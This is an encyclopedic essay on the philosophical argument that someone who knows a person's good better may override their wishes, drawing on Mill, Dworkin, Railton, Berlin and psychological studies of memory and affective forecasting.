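# The argument from superior knowledge: when may someone who knows your good better act against what you want?

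## What is the argument from superior knowledge?

The argument from superior knowledge is a defence of acting for someone's good against that person's wishes. The idea is that one party can understand what is good for another better than the other does, and may act on that understanding. Parents reason this way when they take a protesting child to the dentist, and doctors have reasoned this way when they kept a diagnosis from a patient. Governments rely on something like it when they require motorcyclists to wear helmets or forbid swimming at a beach without a lifeguard. Philosophers mostly discuss these cases as paternalism, which means interfering with someone without their consent to benefit them.

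The standard test case comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), an early and still influential attack on paternalism. A man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and an officer who knows the danger has no time to warn him. Mill allows the officer, or anyone else, to seize the man and turn him back. He argues that this does not really infringe the man's liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man "does not desire to fall into the river".

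Now suppose the traveller knows about the rotten planks and wants to cross anyway, for the thrill. Mill thinks that when harm is possible but not certain, only the traveller can judge whether his motive is worth the risk. Others may warn him but not hold him back, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin adds a case that Mill's passage does not mention, in which the traveller knows the bridge will collapse and wants to die. People who agree about the earlier cases disagree about this one.

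The officer needs a different kind of knowledge for each traveller. To stop the ignorant traveller, he needs to know the condition of the timber and make a safe guess about what the man wants. To stop the thrill-seeker, he would have to know that the thrill is not worth the risk to this particular man. To stop the suicidal traveller, he would have to know that going on living would be good for him. An engineer can check the timber by inspecting it, but it is much less clear what evidence would settle the other two questions.

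### The four premises

The argument involves two parties, a knower and an individual subject. The knower claims to know what is good for the subject better than the subject does. Someone's good, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. To override a subject is to act for its good against what it says it wants or seems to want. The argument runs as follows.

1. What the subject now says or seems to want does not settle what is good for it.
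2. The knower judges the subject's good more reliably than the subject does.
3. Acting on the knower's judgement leaves the subject better off, even after counting the costs of overriding.
4. If acting on that judgement leaves the subject better off, the knower may do it.

The argument concludes that the knower may override the subject. All four premises seem true of the man who does not know about the bridge. That is why the example is so persuasive, but also why it proves less than people sometimes think.

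The first premise is the easiest to accept. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi imagines a man called Ron, who has severe pneumonia. Drug A is the best treatment, but Ron wrongly believes that drug B is, and asks for B, which would do little for him. Harsanyi distinguishes Ron's actual preferences, shown in his choices and words, from his informed preferences, the ones he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Ron's informed preference is for A.

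Actual preferences divide further into stated and apparent preferences. A stated preference is what the subject says it wants, and an apparent preference is what an observer infers it wants from its behaviour. The two can differ, as in Harsanyi's example of a drug addict who decides after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug, and then keeps taking it. He says he wants to stop, but an observer who only watched him would conclude that he wants to continue. Harsanyi sides with the considered decision, at least where the addict shows he is serious, for instance by seeking medical help.

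Nobody can observe an informed preference. Harsanyi says it is a theoretical construct, so someone who appeals to another person's informed preference is estimating it. With Ron the estimate is easy, because he wants to recover and only one of the drugs will help much. Other cases are harder. Harsanyi mentions that Freud refused strong painkillers in his painful last illness because he would rather suffer and think clearly, and a doctor who knew every medical fact might well have guessed the opposite.

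Premise 2 requires the knower to know this subject's good better than the subject does. The knower can still make mistakes, but general expertise is not enough. Mill thought that people usually know their own circumstances best, and the premise is weakest where he is right.

Even a correct judgement can be a bad one to act on. Being grabbed causes the ignorant traveller a moment's indignity, but other overrides do far more harm. Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, an essay from the early 1970s, quotes Mill's view that the mistakes a person makes against advice do less harm than letting others constrain him to "what they deem his good". People also disagree about what a person's good includes. If it consists of things like health, income and a long life, then whether an override does more good than harm is an empirical question. Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out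 that the question is only partly empirical if a person's good also includes making their own decisions. In that case, the override itself takes away some of the person's good.

The last premise is a moral principle, and someone could accept the other three and still reject it. Dworkin considers the view that whether one may act depends only on whether the act benefits the person without injuring anyone else. He finds this very implausible because it ignores the means used to achieve the good. According to Andrew Cohen's review of Jason Hanna's 2018 book *In Our Best Interest*, Hanna defends a similar view, that intervention is permissible when, all things considered, it serves the target's best interest and wrongs no third party.

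Cohen replies on behalf of a person who does not want to fail but would rather be free to fail than live under other people's protection. He does not think her unreasonable, and there seems to be no good reason to. Cohen's discussion contains two versions of her objection. In the first, freedom is part of what makes her life go well, so overriding her choice may not benefit her after all, and premise 3 is false. In the second, others must respect her freedom whether or not it improves her life, so premise 3 can be true but premise 4 should be rejected. The difference matters because evidence about how overrides turn out is relevant only to the first version.

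### Advising, deceiving and deciding for the silent

People with superior knowledge can often use it to help someone without overriding that person's wishes. Mill holds in *On Liberty* that a person's own good justifies reasoning with him, persuading him or entreating him, but not compelling him. He would let the state require a label warning that a drug is dangerous, since the buyer "cannot wish not to know" this. But he opposes requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would make the drug expensive, and sometimes impossible, to get for legitimate uses. A label gives the buyer the expert's knowledge but leaves the decision to him, whereas a certificate requirement lets the expert decide.

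The bridge case is designed to exclude this option. In Mill's version there is no time for a warning, and in Dworkin's retelling the traveller speaks only Japanese, so the onlookers cannot make him understand. If the officer had ten more seconds and shared a language with the traveller, he would have no excuse for using force before trying to talk to him.

Deception differs from coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that coercion makes an option worse, whereas a lie can make an option harder to take without making it worse, and the person does not see the difficulty. Some lies do not influence a choice at all. For example, a doctor may tell a dying patient that his disease is not fatal only to spare him a depression. The lie overrides the patient's stated preference if he has asked for the truth, but if he has never raised the subject, he may have no preference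 to override. Either way, the patient cannot object to a lie he has not noticed, and the doctor must also justify the lie itself, because on Dworkin's account a lie is an abuse of assertion whatever good it does.

Finally, some subjects have no view to override. Kalle Grill's encyclopedia article *Paternalism* (2012) discusses patients who are unconscious and have made no arrangements in advance. Others can estimate what such a patient would have chosen, going by her earlier decisions and behaviour, or they can ask what a rational and informed person would choose in her circumstances, regardless of her character. Grill calls both hypothetical consent and adds that neither is consent in the strict sense. However, an unconscious Jehovah's Witness, whose religion forbids blood transfusions, does have a view and merely cannot voice it, so giving her blood overrides her just as much as if she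 were awake and refusing.

### Kinds of paternalism

Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proposes three conditions for saying that X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing, or omitting to do, Z:

- Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
- X acts without Y's consent.
- X acts only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare, or in some way promote Y's interests, values or good.

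Dworkin regards the first condition as the trickiest. A wife hides her sleeping pills so that her potentially suicidal husband cannot use them. She acts for his good and without his consent, but Dworkin leaves open whether she has limited his liberty. The second condition covers people who have neither agreed nor refused, including those unaware that anything is happening.

The third condition concerns X's reasons, so the same law can be paternalistic under one justification and not under another. Dworkin observed in his earlier essay that the Rhode Island Supreme Court had upheld a motorcycle helmet law on the ground that injured riders might become a burden on the public. He thought this reasoning dubious, but it was not paternalistic. The condition also requires only that X believe the act is good for Y, so X may be entirely wrong about that and still be a paternalist.

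Not every paternalist has superior knowledge, and some do not even claim it. Grill describes a smoker who takes a pack of cigarettes on a hike because quitting is too hard for him. His friend throws the pack into a stream. They may agree completely that the smoker would be better off without cigarettes, and the friend simply finds it easy to throw them away. Many definitions add a fourth condition, that the paternalist considers herself superior in some way. Michael Cholbi's *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* describes a family of theories on which paternalism is wrong because it disregards a person's rational will, in effect substituting the paternalists' "own presumably superior judgments" for it. Paternalists who make the argument from superior knowledge do consider their own judgment superior.

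Two distinctions divide the cases further. The first, between soft and hard paternalism, depends on whether the subject's choice is voluntary and informed. A soft paternalist will stop the traveller at the bridge to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows, and wants to die, the soft paternalist must let him go on. A hard paternalist thinks it is at least sometimes permissible to stop him anyway.

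The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the distinction its modern form. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005), Richard Arneson explains that Feinberg denied that preventing harm to a person is ever a good reason for the criminal law to forbid that person's sufficiently voluntary choices. Feinberg would therefore reject a law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets, but accept one requiring them to take a safety course before deciding for themselves, since the course helps ensure that their decision is voluntary. Cohen reports that Hanna finds this position unstable, because a rider who doesn't want to take the course is also being forced to do something for his own good.

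It is also hard to say how voluntary a choice must be to rule out interference. Voluntariness comes in degrees, and Antal Szerletics, in *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalism and mental capacity* (2025), notes that Feinberg himself used a sliding scale on which factors such as the size and risk of the harm affect how voluntary a choice must be. That is sensible in the bridge case, but Grill warns against calling a choice involuntary just because its consequences look bad, since the onlooker is then imposing his own standard of what is reasonable. Soft paternalism seems to require the knower to judge only whether the man knows about the planks. Once the answer depends on how bad the outcome would be, the knower is again relying on his own opinion of the man's good.

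The second distinction, between weak and strong paternalism, depends on the kind of mistake being corrected. A weak paternalist corrects mistaken means, and so may make a driver wear a seat belt if she really does prefer safety to convenience. A strong paternalist is also willing to correct mistaken ends, and would make a rider wear a helmet even if he sincerely cares more about the wind in his hair than about his safety. In Dworkin's other example, a man is about to jump from a window. A weak paternalist may restrain him if he believes he will float gently to the ground, but only a strong paternalist may restrain him if he is jumping because he believes in being spontaneous.

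The two distinctions often give the same verdict, but they can come apart. Take a driver who values her safety, knows the risks, and leaves the belt off out of laziness. She has chosen poor means to her own end, so a weak paternalist may buckle her in. If her laziness still counts as voluntary, a soft paternalist may not. (The vocabulary is treacherous. Feinberg first used "weak" and "strong" for what he later called soft and hard, and economists often say "soft" when they only mean mild.)

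### Plato's doctor and Mill's children

The argument is far older than the word "paternalism", which Mill never used. Grill dates the word's common use to the late nineteenth century, when it mostly described benevolence within a hierarchy, such as a factory owner's towards his workers or a slave owner's towards his slaves.

Plato's *Statesman*, in Harold Fowler's 1925 translation, already contains most of the reasoning. The main speaker, the Stranger, asks what makes a government genuine and takes the physician as his model. Physicians may cure us "against our will or with our will", by cutting or burning, and we still call them physicians provided that they work by science and leave us healthier. The Stranger says that, likewise, if rulers truly possess the science of ruling and make the city better, it does not matter whether their subjects are willing. Such rulers may even kill or banish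 some of the citizens. His young companion finds this reasonable and objects only to the idea of governing without laws.

The Stranger thinks such rulers are rare. When he asks whether even fifty people in a city of a thousand could acquire the science, his companion says they could not, and the Stranger agrees that one should look for it in one or two people, or very few. The comparison with medicine fails in two ways. First, the patient who is cut is the one who gets better, whereas the banished citizen suffers for the good of everybody else. Second, the Stranger infers too quickly that a ruler's skill permits him to use force. He argues that a patient whom a good doctor forces into better treatment cannot complain that the treatment was unscientific. Unscientific error in politics is called injustice, so he concludes that subjects whom a ruler forces to do better cannot complain of injustice.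 But the patient could accept that the treatment was good medicine and still object to being forced. Plato gives the Stranger no reply to this objection, and premise 4 depends on having one.

Mill argues in *On Liberty* that a person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" for compelling him. He immediately exempts children, who still need others to take care of them and protect them from their own actions. Dworkin's reason for this exemption is that children lack some of the emotional and cognitive capacities that fully rational decisions require. For example, they find it very hard to put off a pleasure for long. Mill also exempts "barbarians", for whom he considers despotism legitimate so long as it aims at their improvement and achieves it. He thus keeps the argument from superior knowledge but limits it to people with immature faculties, among whom he includes whole peoples.

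Mill was more careful about overriding people in his own society. Szerletics reads him as opposed to overriding children automatically, partly because children can judge some matters competently and partly because they cannot learn to decide without practice. Szerletics also points to Mill's complaints about English lunacy proceedings, in which people pried into the smallest details of a person's daily life and showed the jury anything unusual as evidence of insanity. Someone who claims to know better can hardly lose under such a procedure, because the disputed choice is itself treated as proof that the person is unfit to choose.

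## What must a person's good be, for someone else to know it better?

Almost everyone would agree that Harsanyi's Ron can ask for drug B without it being good for him. Ron is an easy case for the first premise because he is wrong only about the means. Harder cases depend on what a person's good consists of, and philosophers disagree about that. Some think it is pleasure. Others think it is getting what one actually wants, or what one would want with better information. Still others think that certain things are good for people whether they want them or not. An outsider has much more room to know better on some of these theories than on others.

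Suppose Ruth, who is nineteen and has a rare gift for mathematics, wants to leave university to work in a friend's bakery. Her tutor thinks she would be better off staying. He can advise her to stay, or he can override her by refusing her the form she needs to leave. What he would need to know about her before doing that depends on which theory of a person's good is true.

### One student, four theories

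Hedonists hold that a life goes well for a person to the extent that she enjoys it. Sumner's *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) states the view more carefully, saying that what counts is whether she finds her life, or the main things in it, agreeable or satisfying. Ruth can hardly be wrong about whether she is miserable this week. But to decide whether to leave, she has to predict how she will feel next winter, when she gets up at three to light the ovens. For her tutor to know her good better, he would have to predict how she will feel if she stays and if she leaves better than she can.

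Most philosophers think a person's good depends on more than her feelings. Jennifer Hawkins (2015), in *Well-Being*, lists the examples that usually persuade them. A spouse is happy only because she trusts a partner who is deceiving her. A man's supposed friends secretly despise him. A woman dies in the false belief that her most important project succeeded. If these people are worse off than they feel, an outsider can know something about their good that they couldn't learn by introspection. Suppose Ruth's friend privately thinks her a fool and wants only her savings. If the tutor knows this, he knows something about how well her life at the bakery would go, even if she would never find out and would enjoy every day of it.

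On the second theory, Ruth's good consists of getting what she actually wants. Robert Noggle (1999) explains in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* that this theory is appealing because it makes it obvious why a person's good should matter to her. It also leaves the tutor the least room to know Ruth's good better than she does. She wants to leave, so leaving is good for her at least in that respect. She could still be wrong about whether it is good for her overall, because leaving might keep her from more of the other things she wants than she realises. But to know better, the tutor would need to know everything she wants and how strongly she wants it, and she is usually the better authority on both.

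The simplest version of this theory counts every desire, and that can't be right. Noggle imagines wanting a wrench only because you falsely believe that it will do the job. Getting the wrench does you no good. The obvious repair is to count only desires that involve no mistake, which leads to the third theory, that a person's good is what she would want if she were well informed. But Noggle shows how hard it is to stop once the repairs have begun:

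- Cathy would love a cat but does not want one, because she falsely believes she is allergic. So the theory must also count desires she would have if she had no false beliefs.
- Dave is lonely and has never thought of getting a cat. He has no false belief, only a gap in his knowledge, so the theory must fill in missing information.
- Some people believe their friends' reports that opera is wonderful and still have no wish to go. They would need to experience it, and perhaps to learn how to listen.
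- Someone may be too shy to enjoy performing, or too impatient to enjoy being a parent, and might find either one rewarding with a different character.

Ruth could be making any of these mistakes. She may wrongly believe that mathematicians are finished at twenty-five, or never have heard of the branch of mathematics she would love. She may need a year of research before she enjoys it, or more patience than she has. But if the tutor appeals to what she would want if she were more patient, he is preferring a different character for her rather than correcting her view of the world. Noggle asks how anyone could say which character traits are ideal. He might want a life of meditation if he became more spiritual, or a business degree if he became more worldly. A belief is correct if it is true, but there is no such test for a trait unless one already knows what is good for the person.

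The fourth theory makes the first premise plainly true. If things such as knowledge, friendship and achievement are good for people whether or not they want them, Ruth could have all the facts, be happy at the bakery, and still have missed something good for her. Her tutor would need to know which things belong on the list of such goods, and how much each counts in a life like hers. A degree offers knowledge, but the bakery offers friendship and, for all he knows, achievement. It is unclear what expertise would help him judge this, and skill at teaching mathematics would not. Noggle adds that such a list may include things that do not matter to the person at all, which makes it odd to say that they improve her life *for her*.

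### Railton's improved self

Informed-desire theories suit the argument from superior knowledge particularly well because an outsider can correct the subject, but the standard for the correction still comes from the subject's own psychology. Peter Railton set out one of the best-known versions, which has four steps, in *Moral Realism* (1986).

1. Take an actual person, A, with all his present wants.
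2. Imagine that A acquires complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and perfect judgement about means to ends. Railton calls the result A+.
3. Ask A+ what he would want A to want, if he were to find himself in A's actual position. The question is not what A+ wants for himself. A+ has no use for more information, because he already has it all, but A may need it badly.
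4. Identify the facts about A and his situation that A+ relies on in answering. These facts give A what Railton calls an objective interest, and something is good for A if and only if it would satisfy one.

Railton's example is Lonnie, who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He does not realise that he is dehydrated, and milk would upset his stomach and make the dehydration worse. Lonnie-Plus, his better-informed self, knows this, and also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear liquids and what would happen if he went without them. Given all this, Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. So clear liquids are good for Lonnie, and the milk he wants is not.

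Railton thinks facts about a person and his circumstances, rather than the responses of an imaginary adviser, make something good for him. He compares this to radioactive decay. If the laws of physics give an event a one-in-five chance, an ideally informed physicist will assign it that probability, but her assigning it does not make the chance one in five. Likewise, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and the drinks available, and Lonnie-Plus merely responds to those facts. This makes it much easier for someone else to know Lonnie's good, because a doctor who spots the dehydration can be right about what he needs without imagining Lonnie-Plus.

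It also helps that Lonnie wants to feel better. Xuanpu Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, considers things that are good for someone in themselves rather than as a means to something else. David, also miserable abroad, feels like turning on the radio, which has only boring news. He doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang argues that Railton has no good answer to whether a fully informed David would want him to go. If outsiders can't tell, the account rests on unexplained personal desires. If they can tell because David already loves music, his good depends on his present state of mind, and Railton wanted it to be independent of that. If they can tell only because he would love music under ideal conditions, the actual David, who may feel nothing for it, has no reason to go.

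The complaint about independence seems mistaken. Railton means that a person's good must not depend on what anybody *believes* about it. David's love of music is a fact about his mind, but he can have it and still be wrong about how he would enjoy his evening. The worry about outsiders is more serious for the argument from superior knowledge, whether or not it refutes Railton. There may well be a fact about whether the festival would be good for David that nobody around him can know.

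### Can the adviser do the job?

Several philosophers have argued that A+ is incoherent or irrelevant to A, not just hard to consult. David Sobel concludes in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the whole approach is unworkable. Ruth's adviser must compare a life in mathematics with a life in the bakery, and with every other life open to her. The adviser presumably has to experience each life to know what it is like.

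*Against utilitarianism*, an online essay by Gwern, describes a dilemma for the adviser. If she lives the lives in sequence and remembers them all, she arrives at the bakery after a whole career in mathematics and does not experience baking as Ruth would. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she experiences each one freshly, but her judgements from different lives may conflict, and she needs some way of deciding which to trust.

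Gwern replies that the dilemma has force only if the adviser must never make a mistake. People often make rough comparisons between lives, and these may be good enough. A person also probably doesn't have to live a life to judge it. In the discussion of another online essay, *Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he doesn't consider this a reason to give him any.

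These replies work if the adviser is a way of *finding out* what is good for Ruth. They work less well if the adviser's verdict *makes* something good for Ruth, because the verdict then can't be mistaken. A reader's comment under Gwern's essay quotes a related point from the philosopher David Enoch. We keep a watch's battery charged because we want the watch to match the time, which does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and we would not have this reason to charge it. Similarly, improving Ruth before asking what she wants seems to make sense only if the improvement helps her to see something that is already there. Railton can answer that the facts about Ruth are already there. But he identifies the relevant facts by asking which ones A+ would rely on, so he still needs A+ to give a reasonably definite answer.

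Connie Rosati raises a different objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), which Kurt Norlin (1995) reviewed. She argues that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and that her adviser may be a stranger to her. For example, a woman might freely point out her friends' faults and lack the empathy to notice how this hurts them. Her adviser must have that empathy to understand the situation fully. The adviser may therefore want her to be kinder, but she may not care, just as someone who hates chocolate need not care that an imaginary chocolate-loving version of her would order a chocolate pie. Rosati also doubts that one adviser could fully appreciate both a sympathetic life and an obtuse one. The adviser would have to change so much between the two that no settled personality would remain to prefer either.

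There are several ways to make the adviser more like the person she advises. Norlin suggests giving her only information the actual person could take in, and thinks Rosati might accept such a theory. Noggle would tie a person's good to the central concerns that make her who she is, and leave her more peripheral desires open to correction. Gerald Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, counts a person's ideals as part of her motivation, so that she can care about becoming someone she is not yet. Alexander Sarch (2010) instead rejects Rosati's starting point, that nothing can be good in itself for a person who is incapable of caring about it. He examines five arguments for this claim and finds that none succeeds. If he is right, the adviser's strangeness is less of a problem for a theory of welfare, though it might still be a good reason for Ruth to be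 suspicious of anyone who acts in the adviser's name.

In Sobel's extreme case of such strangeness, an adviser who has known something close to perfection might conclude that the actual person, with her limited life, would be better off dead. Railton's third step should prevent this, because A+ has to consider what he would want from within A's position, and A has never known anything close to perfection. But Railton concedes that A+ may be psychologically unable to set his own desires aside.

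The remaining difficulty is how the adviser learns the facts. Richard Brandt, whose 1979 theory influenced Railton's, had proposed that a rational desire is one that survives repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant information. David Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objected that the same facts can move a person differently depending on how one presents them. Ruth might react one way to a table of graduate salaries and another way to an afternoon with a bored actuary, even if both were accurate. Railton admits that informing people may disturb the desires one hopes to measure, and that his hope of a definite answer rests partly on a "big 'if'", namely that the order in which a person learns things makes no difference in the end.

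A theory of welfare can perhaps accept some indefiniteness. Railton allows that several options may be equally good for A, and a commenter on Gwern's essay suggests that when equally well-informed versions of a person disagree, the options are incomparable. That saves the theory but creates a problem for Ruth's tutor. Lonnie-Plus would recommend clear liquids however he learned about dehydration, but Ruth's well-informed selves may disagree if she would come to love mathematics by staying and baking by leaving. Her wish to leave would then not settle what is good for her, just as the first premise says. But nothing else would settle it either, so the tutor would have nothing to know better than she does.

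### Berlin's "real self"

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford, Isaiah Berlin worries about how people use ideas like A+. He does not deny that one person can know another's good better, and he accepts that it is sometimes justifiable to coerce people for the sake of a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. He thinks this implies at most that they would not resist if they were as rational and wise as the person coercing them.

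But that person may go further and claim that people already want what they are resisting, because each of them contains a hidden rational self that wants it, and that only this "real" self's wishes count. He can then ignore, bully or even torture actual people on behalf of their real selves. Berlin adds that the real self may become something larger than the individual, such as a tribe, a church or a state, whose will its members supposedly share. He calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to treat what someone would choose if he were different as what he actually chooses.

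Ruth's tutor could say that he held back her form because staying is better for her, but then he admits that he stopped her, and she can ask what gave him the right. If he says instead that deep down she wanted to stay, he claims to have done what she wanted, and there seems to be nothing left to justify. Ruth can't easily contradict him either, because he will attribute her protests to her superficial self. In a 1962 television interview, reproduced on the Isaiah Berlin website's page on *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin said that people need other goods besides freedom and must sometimes be given them whether they want them or not, but that "curtailing freedom isn't the same as freedom".

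People don't make this error when they use informed-preference theories only as theories of welfare. Railton says that Lonnie wants milk and that milk is bad for him, not that he secretly wants clear liquids. Harsanyi's informed preferences are also hypothetical. A doctor who gives Ron drug A against his wishes has overridden him, even if she is serving his informed preference. Berlin's warning applies when someone moves from "he would want this if he knew more" to "this is what he really wants", and from there to "he has agreed to it".

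In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Nir Ben-Moshe distinguishes overriding someone's wishes by appeal to that person's own values from doing so by imposing somebody else's. A doctor who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness because society thinks the patient's religion is mistaken is imposing outside values. Ben-Moshe contrasts this with the case of Mr. R., a father of three who is paralysed and dependent on a ventilator after a riding accident. Within days, he asks his doctors to disconnect it. Two years earlier, he had considered exactly this possibility and told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern wants to refuse the request because Mr. R. is not thinking in terms of the values he has long lived by.

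Ben-Moshe is surely right that the intern has a better case than the doctor who gives the blood, because Mr. R.'s earlier statement is evidence of what he values. But Ben-Moshe also describes the intern as protecting what Mr. R. "really" prefers. He argues that if Mr. R. could come to recognise the authority of his true or ideal self by deliberating, that self has conclusive authority to approve of the intervention. Berlin warns against this step. The ideal self is not another person who can approve on Mr. R.'s behalf, and Mr. R. himself has not approved of the intervention.

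Ben-Moshe adds safeguards that Berlin's despot would not accept. The override must leave Mr. R. able to think the matter through. If he talks it over for an extended period and still wants to die, his doctors should accept that this may be what he really values, because insisting otherwise might be "mere bluff". In the meantime, they should have to explain themselves to others who can hold them to account. Under these conditions, the actual Mr. R. can eventually disprove the claim about his true self.

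### Choosing as part of the good

Ruth could also tell her tutor that deciding what to do with her life is part of what makes it go well. Mill thought something similar, and called the third chapter of *On Liberty* *Of Individuality, as One of the Elements of Well-Being*. He accepts that the young should learn from what other people have found out, but thinks a mature person is entitled to interpret that experience in his own way and work out how much of it applies to him. He also says that if someone has a reasonable amount of sense and experience, their own way of arranging their life is best because it is theirs, even if it is not the best in itself.

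Berlin complains that Mill runs two ideas together. One is that interference is bad in itself, and the other is that people need freedom in order to become original, independent and honest. Berlin regards the second as a doubtful empirical claim. He cites Mill's Victorian critic James Stephen, who argued that strict Calvinist communities and armies produce at least as much integrity and fiery individualism as tolerant societies do. If choosing were valuable only because it builds character, the tutor might know a better way to build Ruth's. But if choosing is itself part of her good, he takes some of that good away by holding back the form, whatever that does for her character.

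If choosing is one element of well-being, overriding a real choice always makes the person worse off in one way, but other elements will sometimes matter more. Taking drug B away from Ron deprives him of one decision, which he based on a mistake, but it may save his life and so let him make all his later decisions. An ideal adviser could also take the value of choosing into account. A+ might want A to make certain choices for himself, even knowing that A will make some of them badly.

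The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended a stronger view in *Foundations of Liberal Equality* (1990), that nothing makes a person's life better unless she endorses it as valuable. If so, a degree that Ruth considers worthless does her no good, however much mathematics she learns. But even this view does not rule out every override. Ron already thinks recovering is worthwhile, so his doctor can still benefit him by changing the drug.

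On either view, a person loses most by being overruled when the choice shapes most of their life. Ruth's tutor would have to show that the degree is worth more to her than deciding for herself, even though the decision will partly determine what she comes to value.

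## Who judges a person's good more accurately, the person or an informed outsider?

The second premise requires Ruth's tutor to judge her good more reliably than she does. He has watched many students decide whether to stay, while she has nineteen years' experience of her own life. Showing that people make terrible decisions about their own lives isn't enough to support the premise, because outsiders might make worse ones.

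### Mill on self-knowledge

Mill expected people to judge their own good more accurately than outsiders do. In the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*, he claims that adults of ordinary understanding care far more about their own well-being than anyone else does, unless somebody is strongly attached to them. They also know their own feelings and circumstances, he says, by means "immeasurably surpassing those that can be possessed by any one else". Society has to rely on general presumptions about how people should live. These may be false, and even when they are true, Mill thinks that people who see a case only from outside are as likely as not to misapply them. He infers that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place".

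Both claims are plausible, but the inference from them is weaker. Caring about a result gives people a motive to find out the truth, but fear can also make them avoid it, as when a man ignores a lump for a year. And people can know their own feelings and circumstances very well without knowing much about the other things that affect their good. Harsanyi's Ron, for example, knew better than any doctor how his chest felt but still asked for the wrong drug.

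Bill Glod, a critic of paternalism, says its modern defenders mostly rely on cases like Ron's, or on people too weak-willed to serve their own ends. For example, a heavy smoker who badly wants to live to see his grandchildren should probably quit. In *For Your Own Good*, Andre and Velasquez report a more radical doubt, that people with low self-esteem or a history of childhood abuse may not have a true sense of who they are.

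Mill imagines an opponent who wants to forbid only what people have tried and condemned since the beginning of the world. He answers that society has had everyone's childhood to teach them better. That may be a good reason not to punish adults for drinking, but it doesn't show that the accumulated experience is wrong about drink.

Mill is also arguing against laws, which a majority imposes on strangers. A wife or a family doctor knows far more about the individual than a majority does. Whether they know enough is an empirical question, and psychologists and medical researchers have collected a fair amount of evidence on it since his time.

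### Remembering pain and predicting pleasure

People often decide what to do by remembering how things went last time. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether such memories are a good guide. Thirty-two male students at the University of California each held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, which is moderately painful. They held the other hand in for 90 seconds. The first 60 seconds were the same as in the short trial, and during the last 30 the water warmed by about one degree, which still hurt, but less for most of them. Some students had the long trial first and others the short one. The experimenter then told them to expect a third trial and let them choose which of the two to repeat.

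Twenty-two of the 32 students (69%) chose the long trial. It contained all the pain of the short one and more, so nobody who wanted to minimise pain should have chosen it. The students had also turned a dial throughout to show their discomfort. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points at the end, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly. In a repetition without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial. Most of the original students remembered correctly which trial had lasted longer, but they tended to say, wrongly, that it had caused less discomfort overall.

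Kahneman and colleagues' explanation is that people judge a past episode by roughly averaging its worst and last moments, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Adding a milder ending therefore improves the memory even though it adds pain.

The students' choice was not a mistake if a better memory is worth half a minute of mild pain. But none of them mentioned this advantage, and Kahneman and colleagues doubt that a student with his hand in the water would have turned down a towel after 60 seconds. That seems right about cold water, but it is less obvious for experiences that people remember for decades, where the memory could easily matter more than the extra minutes.

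Even if the students were wrong, an observer might have been wrong too. In an earlier study, patients having a colonoscopy rated their discomfort every minute. The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, but duration had no significant effect on how bad the patients later said the procedure had been. The attending doctor and nurse, who did not see the patients' ratings, also rated each patient's overall discomfort, and they neglected duration too. An outsider could have corrected everyone's error by adding up the minute-by-minute ratings, but would have had to rely on the patients' own reports.

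Kahneman and colleagues also describe a doctor who could add a few minutes of milder pain to the end of a procedure, purely to improve the patient's memory of it. Most patients would probably refuse if she described this in advance, but most would probably ask for the longer version if they had experienced both. A doctor who wants to act on her patient's informed preference has to decide whether the second choice is better informed because it draws on direct experience, or worse informed because it relies on a distorted memory.

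People also misjudge experiences they have not had yet. According to Wilson and Gilbert (2005), they tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them. They concentrate on the event and forget that other things will be going on at the same time. Ruth, for example, may picture her alarm going off at three every morning for the rest of her life and forget that she will also have friends and holidays. People also fail to foresee how quickly they will make sense of what has happened, especially when it is bad.

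In 2009, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues tested whether people predict their own feelings better when they learn how someone else felt about the same experience. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Bownds, 2009) reproduces much of their account. Twenty-five women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a particular man. Some read his profile and saw his photograph, while others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. The second group made half as many wrong predictions, according to Scientific American's *Peers Know You Better Than You Do*. In a second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel after another student had evaluated them. They predicted more accurately when they knew how someone else had felt about being evaluated than when they had read the evaluation.

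This counts against Mill, because the other woman knew nothing about the person whose enjoyment her verdict predicted. But the method works only when the differences between people's reactions are smaller than the errors people make in imagining their own. Gilbert thinks they usually are. In Harvard Magazine, he predicts that if two random people ranked every possible human experience from best to worst, their lists would overlap by 99%. Perhaps they would, but most of the agreement would be on obvious preferences, such as a warm bath over a broken leg, where nobody needs advice. People would probably differ on Ruth's choice between mathematics and baking.

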